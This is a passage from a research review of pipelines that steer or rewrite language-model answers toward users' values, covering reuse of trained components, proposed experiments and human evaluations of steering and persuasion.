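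SVGT increased response time by 52% to 65% and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 55% to 53%. More importantly for reuse, Chen, Sun and colleagues trained a new module for each of the four models. They showed that the design can be reused, but they didn't move a trained module from one model to another. Doing so would be difficult because models have internal states of different sizes and may represent harm differently. Aligner avoids this problem because it takes only text as input.

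### Does the rewriter still need the original answer?

In the experiments on Aligner, gains varied widely between base models. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no variation. Its system, RPO, rewrites answers from closed-weight models to match a particular user's habits rather than their values. The four tasks are tagging films as the user would, predicting the user's product ratings, writing titles for the user's papers, and paraphrasing tweets in the user's style.

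The base model first writes a generic answer. A retriever uses the question and that answer to find relevant items in the user's history, and a rewriter with 7 billion weights then revises the answer. Hao and colleagues trained the rewriter in two stages. In the first, GPT-4.1-mini wrote out the reasoning that leads from a generic answer to the user's real one, and supervised fine-tuning trained the rewriter on these examples. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded rewrites that matched the real answers and penalized moving too far from the first-stage model. The rewriter saw two items from the user's history at first and up to six later, so that it learned to handle less relevant items.

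For users who weren't in the training data, RPO tagged 35.5% of films correctly, compared with 29.1% for HYDRA, a trained adapter for closed models, and 28.2% for a prompt containing retrieved examples. The prompted model wasn't trained on these tasks, so comparing RPO with it doesn't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of dividing the work.

Another of Hao and colleagues' experiments helps to separate them. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the personalised answer directly from retrieved examples, it tagged 21.3% of films correctly. When it wrote a generic answer and an untrained rewriter revised it, accuracy was 25.6%. Training the rewriter raised it to 40.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from training. (Accuracy varies a lot between their experiments, so only comparisons within one experiment are safe.)

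To test transfer, Hao and colleagues kept the trained rewriter fixed and changed the base model:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films tagged correctly | 46.5% | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Average error in ratings (lower is better) | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.283 |
| Word overlap with real titles | 0.475 | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Word overlap with real tweets | 0.551 | 0.547 | 0.549 |

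Hao and colleagues conclude that RPO works with any good base model. That may be right, but the rewriter might not be using the original answer at all. It also receives the question and the user's history, which are enough to tag a film or predict a rating. They don't report how good the three models' original answers were, so it isn't clear that the rewriter had any differences in quality to make up for.

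Giving the rewriter a blank answer, or the answer to a different question, would show whether it depends on the base model. If its scores didn't fall, the rewriter would be doing the task without the base model's answer. This would hardly matter for film tags, but a value pipeline relies on the base model for its facts and advice. A rewriter that replaced a large model's medical advice with its own would look as robust to a change of base model as one that kept it. VISA's consistency score gives some protection against this.

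### Changing the neighbours or the goal

Hao and colleagues also changed a neighbouring part, the retriever. RPO's average error in ratings was 0.231 with one retriever, 0.233 with another, and 0.351 with items chosen at random from the user's history. The rewriter can therefore work with a new retriever, as long as the retriever finds relevant items. This exchange is easy because both retrievers pass on the user's past texts, which mean the same whichever retriever found them. Exchanging value assessors could be harder, because a score of 0.5 for security could have a different meaning in each.

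Ji and colleagues instead changed the goal, telling a trained Aligner to prioritise empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness without retraining it. When it corrected GPT-4's answers, the instruction improved the results by 17.7 points for empathy and 21.7 for helpfulness, but only 0.2 for harmlessness. All three goals are close to what Aligner had already learned, so this doesn't show that it could be made to emphasise tradition or ambition.

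Ji and colleagues also found a direction in Aligner's internal states that affects how much it edits an answer. As they added more of this direction, Aligner went from copying the answer to rewriting it heavily, and the amount of editing rose almost in proportion. A value rewriter might allow similar control over the strength of its corrections, although more editing doesn't necessarily mean more of the requested value.

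VISA is harder to adapt to new values because its parts exchange lists of ten numbers, with no place for an eleventh value. Adding one would probably mean retraining all three parts. A rewriter that takes instructions in words, like Aligner, can at least receive a request for a new value, but words are less precise than a numerical target. SVGT has only one dimension, safety. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that developers could swap in modules for different cultures or combine several, but they didn't test this, and they say the effects of competing modules need more research.

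Standard software could make such exchanges easier. IBM's *Core*, part of the documentation for the AI Steerability 360 toolkit, describes a pipeline with four slots. A structural control changes the model itself, a state control changes its internal states, an input control changes the prompt, and an output control determines how the model generates text. Each slot holds at most one method, and an empty slot does nothing. This design suits combinations like Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, which pair a prompt with activation steering.

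The toolkit suits VISA less well because all three of VISA's parts act on a finished answer. They would probably have to share the output slot, and the toolkit would then treat them as one method. The pipeline also loads the base model through Hugging Face's software library, which rules out models available only through an online interface. A shared interface can ensure that two parts connect, but the parts may still use different scales. The documentation describes the software and reports no test results.

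The results for Aligner, Stream Aligner, RPO and SVGT come from benchmarks, not products in daily use. A benchmark's questions don't change after the developer has chosen the settings.

### Taking an assessor to a new kind of text

Researchers have also moved at least one assessor to a new task, and the case illustrates the risks. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues developed a method for labelling Schwartz's values in social media posts so that people could re-rank their feeds. Poole and Jahanbakhsh adapted it to identify the values at stake in a request for advice, and they cite the original method's agreement with human readers as support.

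They reused the design, in which a language model applies written definitions of the values, but the texts are first-person dilemmas instead of posts, and the scale has three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) instead of running from 0 to 6. The question also changed, because a dilemma can involve tradition without expressing support for it.

Good results on posts don't guarantee good results on other texts, partly because a value may be more or less common in those texts. Suppose an assessor detects 90% of the texts that express tradition and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If half of all texts express tradition, 90% of its flags are correct, but if only 10% of texts do, just half of its flags are correct.

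The two uses also differ in how much error they can tolerate. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that participants could distinguish a feed ranked by their chosen values from the usual one, though this became harder when they combined more values. A feed contains many posts, so it can reflect someone's values well even if some labels are wrong.

Choosing the target values for one answer is less forgiving. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system steers toward only two values, so a single wrong relevance score can change the target. Take an invented user with these scores:

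| Value | Priority | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Achievement | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Security | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The system would emphasise self-direction and achievement. If the assessor mistakenly rated the relevance of security as 1 instead of 0.5, the product for security would rise to 0.60 and security would replace achievement. The advice would then shift toward caution instead of success.

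An assessor therefore needs a new check whenever the texts, the question or the use changes. People and the model agreed only modestly in their ratings of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's finished answers, which is a reason to take the need for new checks seriously.

The check also needs a suitable measure. When Chen, Sun and colleagues tested SVGT's encoder and discriminator on conversations from a new source, accuracy only fell from 89.6% to 89.5%. But the probability of scoring a random harmful example above a random harmless one fell from 0.963 to 0.794. If most of the new examples were harmless, the discriminator could miss many of the harmful ones and still be right about 90% of the time.

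### The crossed-parts experiment

To find out whether the parts of a value pipeline are interchangeable, researchers could build two complete pipelines and swap parts between them. Two assessors, two translators and two rewriters make eight combinations. Each combination would rewrite the same answers according to the same instructions. Readers who didn't know which combination had produced a rewrite would judge how far each value had shifted, and the researchers would compare this with the change the user wanted. None of the experiments described here combines all three parts in this way.

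Suppose the average errors, taken over both translators, were as follows:

| | Rewriter 1 | Rewriter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Assessor 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

In this invented example, mixing an assessor from one pipeline with a rewriter from another raises the error by half. An engineer couldn't tell this from the averages, because each assessor and each rewriter has the same average error of 0.375. The researchers therefore need to test the combinations.

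Such a result is plausible, because a rewriter learns the scale of the assessor that trained it. Suppose that assessor overrates security by *b*₁, and an engineer replaces it with one that overrates security by *b*₂. If the original answer's true score is *v* and the user wants a change of Δ, the new target is v + b₂ + Δ. The rewriter still aims for a text that the old assessor would score at that level. Without noise or clipping,

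v_new + b₁ = v + b₂ + Δ,

v_new = v + Δ + (b₂ − b₁).

If the old assessor overrated security by 0.4, replacing it with a perfectly accurate one would make the pipeline worse, because the rewritten answer would fall 0.4 short of the request.

A mismatch of this kind is easy to repair. The researchers could score a few hundred texts with both assessors, work out how to convert one scale into the other, and repeat the experiment with converted scores. If mixing the parts then did no harm, they had differed only in their units. If mixing still did harm, the assessors might label values differently, with one labeling universalism as benevolence, for example, or the rewriter might have learned to exploit mistakes that only its own assessor makes. Retraining each rewriter with the other assessor would then show whether the design can be reused even though the trained rewriter can't.

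The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If the error of a single rewrite has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors are independent, about 140 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between matched and mixed pairs of assessors and rewriters. People would have to judge roughly 1,100 rewrites. Using answers from a second base model would double that number and show whether a rewriter that works with a new base model also works with a new assessor.

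## What human readers notice in steered answers

Most papers on value steering use human ratings to check an assessor's labels. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, for example, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini label answers by whether they expressed a value, and compared its labels with people's. This shows whether people and the assessor interpret the same text alike. Far fewer studies show people both steered and unsteered answers, which is necessary to find out whether they notice the steering.

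### VISA's human evaluation

Chen and colleagues describe two tasks for human annotators. In one, a label check, annotators saw a question, an answer and two analyses of the answer's values, and chose the more accurate and insightful analysis. They preferred analyses that drew on people's written explanations, though the paper gives no numbers.

In the other task, annotators read a question and a model's answer, named the one to three most prominent of Schwartz's ten values, and noted whether the answer promoted or opposed each one. Chen and colleagues report that VISA had a win rate of 57.0% (n = 668), ahead of GPT-4o and DeepSeek. They also report that its answers matched the target on an average of 7.60 of the 10 values.

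The win rate is hard to interpret, because neither task asks anyone to choose between two rewritten answers. Chen and colleagues call it a pairwise preference in a caption but present it in the main text as a result of the value identification task. If it comes from 668 independent choices without ties, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so VISA's lead is probably real but modest. But Chen and colleagues don't say how many annotators took part, how they were recruited, whether they knew which system had written each answer, or how often they agreed. If only a few people made all the choices, the margin of error would be larger.

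A different problem is that the match score can apparently be high even when an annotator sees none of the targeted values in an answer. The score seems to count how many of the ten values have the same sign (promoted, opposed or neutral) for the target and the annotator. Annotators name at most three values, so at least seven are neutral by default. Suppose the target promotes security and achievement, but an annotator sees only benevolence. The target and the annotator disagree on those three values, but the other seven are neutral for both, so the score is 7 out of 10.

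A perfect rewrite can also lose points, because an annotator can name only three of the values that the target emphasises. The target in Chen and colleagues' case study emphasises five, so the highest possible score is 8. An average of 7.60 could be excellent or poor, depending on the targets. Counting only the values that the target or the annotator marks as promoted or opposed would remove the points given for values that neither marks. The original answers should get scores too, because many already promote some of the targeted values.

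### A small change in the values people see

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared steered answers with unsteered ones in the study that produced their 3,060 human ratings of values. Each of the 51 participants read five ordinary answers and five written with a prompt that named selected values. The resulting 510 evaluations covered 95 dilemmas and used a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers told participants to ignore whether they agreed with the advice or cared about the value.

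| Values | Unsteered answers | Prompted answers | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted by the prompt | 4.44 | 4.62 | +0.19 | .031 |
| Relevant but not targeted | 3.99 | 4.00 | +0.01 | .94 |
| Irrelevant to the dilemma | 3.23 | 3.24 | +0.00 | .97 |

(The changes come from unrounded averages. For the unsteered answers, the "targeted" values are those the prompt would have named.)

A rise of 0.19 is about the same as one rating in five going up by a point while the rest stay the same. If the prompt had no effect, a difference this large would appear about 3% of the time, so the evidence for an effect is reasonable but not strong.

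The other two rows suggest that the prompt had few side effects, but the middle row is a little puzzling. The prompt also lists values to play down, and including that list mattered a lot in the automatic tests. If readers had noticed its effect, their ratings of those values should have fallen. Poole and Jahanbakhsh don't report the played-down values separately, so a fall in some relevant values may have cancelled out a rise in others.

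This study covered only prompting. Poole and Jahanbakhsh left out the fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can change an answer's style, and people might have responded to the style instead of the values. As a result, the method with the best automatic score, LoRA adapters combined with the prompt, has no human ratings of value expression.

### Readers on the quality of the reasoning

A separate study of logic did include the fine-tuned model. In that study, 52 people gave 549 ratings to 299 answers, using the same five-point rubric as the automatic judge, GPT-4o. They didn't know which method had produced each answer, and they had to explain every rating in writing.

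| Steering | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Prompt with selected values | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| LoRA adapters and the prompt | 3.88 | 3.41 |

People and GPT-4o ranked the methods in the same order, but people rated the fine-tuned answers 0.22 points lower than the unsteered ones, while GPT-4o rated them 0.56 points lower. The 0.22-point gap is uncertain because each method received only about 180 ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the gap is only about twice its standard error.

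Two people who rated the same answer agreed only weakly, with a κ of 0.10, while a person and GPT-4o had a κ of 0.21. A low κ is partly expected when most answers get a 4 or a 5, because the ratings vary so little. Even so, one person's rating is a poor guide to how another reader would judge the same answer.

### Why people and assessors see different effects

In the automatic tests, the prompt with selected values raised the match with users' priorities (ρ) from 0.13 to 0.37. This increase can't be compared directly with a rise of 0.19 on a six-point scale, because ρ depends only on the order of the values, and a small change in scores can reverse that order. Suppose a user ranks achievement first, self-direction second and caring third, and an answer scores 4, 4 and 5 on them. ρ is then −0.87. If steering raises the achievement score by one point, ρ rises to 0, although the average score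 of the three values rises by only a third of a point.

A direct comparison would use the assessor's ratings of the answers that people read. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that these ratings correlated moderately with people's, but they don't report how much the targeted values rose according to the assessor, so the size of the gap is unknown.

A real gap could have several causes, including careless ratings. Random errors that are as often too high as too low don't change the average difference between two sets of answers, but guesses made without regard to the answer shrink it. If a quarter of the ratings were such guesses, a true rise of 0.25 would show up as 0.19. Readers also had limited room to give higher ratings, since they already gave the targeted values 4.44 out of 6 in unsteered answers.

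The steering may also be too subtle to notice. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) reports a blind comparison between replies steered to sound socially distant and replies with a random change to the model's internal states. The reviewer judged many pairs about the same, but when they noticed a difference, the steered reply seemed more distant. Only one reviewer's records are available, so this result is more an illustration than a measurement. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), the researchers themselves compared emotionally steered texts. Their choices broadly matched GPT-4o's, but with smaller margins between methods.

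An assessor might also react to wording that people ignore. Poole and Jahanbakhsh reduced this risk by telling the model not to name the values and telling the assessor to give no credit for naming them. Subtler cues could remain, such as frequent use of the word "growth" in answers meant to express achievement. Fine-tuning is the most likely method to produce such cues, because its training examples may share a vocabulary.

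*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of human ratings with automatic scores. The study used activation steering at eight strengths, including zero, for each of six emotions. Its 190 participants rated how strongly each text conveyed every emotion, from 0 to 7, and a classifier scored the same texts from 0 to 1.

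At the highest steering strength, people's average rating for disgust rose by 59% of the scale, from 0.75 to 4.86, while the classifier's score rose by roughly 80% of its scale. For joy, people's ratings rose by only 18% of the scale, while the classifier's score again rose by about 80%. People's average rating for anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10, but the classifier's anger score barely rose and its disgust score increased instead. Because the gap varied so much between emotions, no single conversion factor could turn the classifier's scores into people's ratings.

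Readers also noticed emotions that the steering hadn't targeted, while the classifier's scores for these emotions mostly stayed level or fell. This is partly because the classifier's scores must add up to 1, so a rise in one leaves less for the others, whereas people rated each emotion separately. An assessor that scores every value separately avoids this problem, but one that picks a single main value could hide side effects in the same way.

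Strong steering also made the texts harder to understand. Diallo and colleagues recommend a moderate strength of about 0.15, at which readers noticed most of the emotions and could still follow the text. Values may be harder to notice than emotions, because they often appear in the reasons for a recommendation.

### Do people want answers that match their values?

People can recognise answers that fit them when the contrast is large. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants found answers to personal questions from a persona built on their own values much more "like me" than answers from one built on opposing values. But on questions about meaning in life, some rated both personas highly, because each captured a different side of them.

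*Value Portrait* (2025) required test answers whose appeal to people would depend on those people's values. Asking a model to write an answer for a particular value worked poorly. Asking it for five varied answers worked better, and about 70% of these correlated meaningfully with some value. An answer can therefore seem to an assessor to express a value without appealing to the people who hold it.

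Whether people prefer matched advice is a further question. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors' replies to each of eight dilemmas. In one, a parent who cares most about family has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. These are the three advisors and how often participants chose each as the one they would ask about a similar decision:

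| Recommendation | Reason | Fits the parent's values | Share of choices, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children | Recommendation and reason | 31% |
| Keep the family time | It leaves you free for a bigger offer later | Recommendation only | 29% |
| Take the promotion | The money will help you care for them | Reason only | 40% |

Park and colleagues used a questionnaire to infer which decision each participant favoured. Participants most often chose the advisor that used their values to argue for the opposite decision. The researchers suggest that people may want an alternative perspective based on what they care about. A simpler explanation is that some participants actually favoured that decision, since a person who puts family first may still want a promotion.

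VISA's rewriter has to keep the advice, so the comparison closest to its task is between the two advisors that gave the same recommendation for different reasons. Participants chose them almost equally often, and the 1.9-percentage-point difference could easily be chance. They could presumably tell the reasons apart, because separate annotators had identified the intended value at least 85% of the time. So when a recommendation already suits someone's values, better-matched reasons may add little to its appeal. The study can't show whether such reasons matter when the recommendation doesn't suit the person's values, because no advisor gave an unsuitable recommendation for unsuitable reasons.

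Preferences changed when participants considered using the advisors for new tasks. The advisor that matched both their values and the favoured decision gained 12.9 points relative to the one that matched only the reasons, though no advisor was then clearly ahead. Participants also became less willing to use any of them, rejecting all three in 12% of choices for consultation, 27% for drafting a message and 38% for acting on the person's behalf.

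A questionnaire also doesn't fully predict which values people want to see more of. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people set the values that ranked their social media feeds, the settings correlated with their personal values at 0.39 on average. A pipeline that takes its targets from a questionnaire may therefore need to let users adjust them.

### Do matched answers persuade more?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that value-matched advice is likely to be more persuasive, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. The nearest large experiment concerns opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in Britain spent a few minutes talking with a version of GPT-5 about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. The model was prompted to take a particular side.

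People rated a model that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. But they changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Some of this difference may be statistical, because people who give a strong opinion once tend to give a milder one when asked again, which would look as if the opposing model had persuaded them. Still, the result is a reason not to measure persuasion by asking people how persuasive an answer was.

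Other experiments reviewed by Eder and colleagues found that personalised messages do persuade better. Political advertisements matched to people's personalities were slightly more persuasive, and GPT-4 was more effective in debates when it knew its opponent's demographic details. In these experiments, the argument was adapted to the person but its conclusion stayed the same. VISA's approach is closer to this than to changing the model's opinion.

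A direct test would give people the same recommendation with matched reasons, mismatched reasons or the original wording, and record their decisions before and after reading it. Some recommendations should be bad, to show whether matched reasons make people more likely to accept those too.
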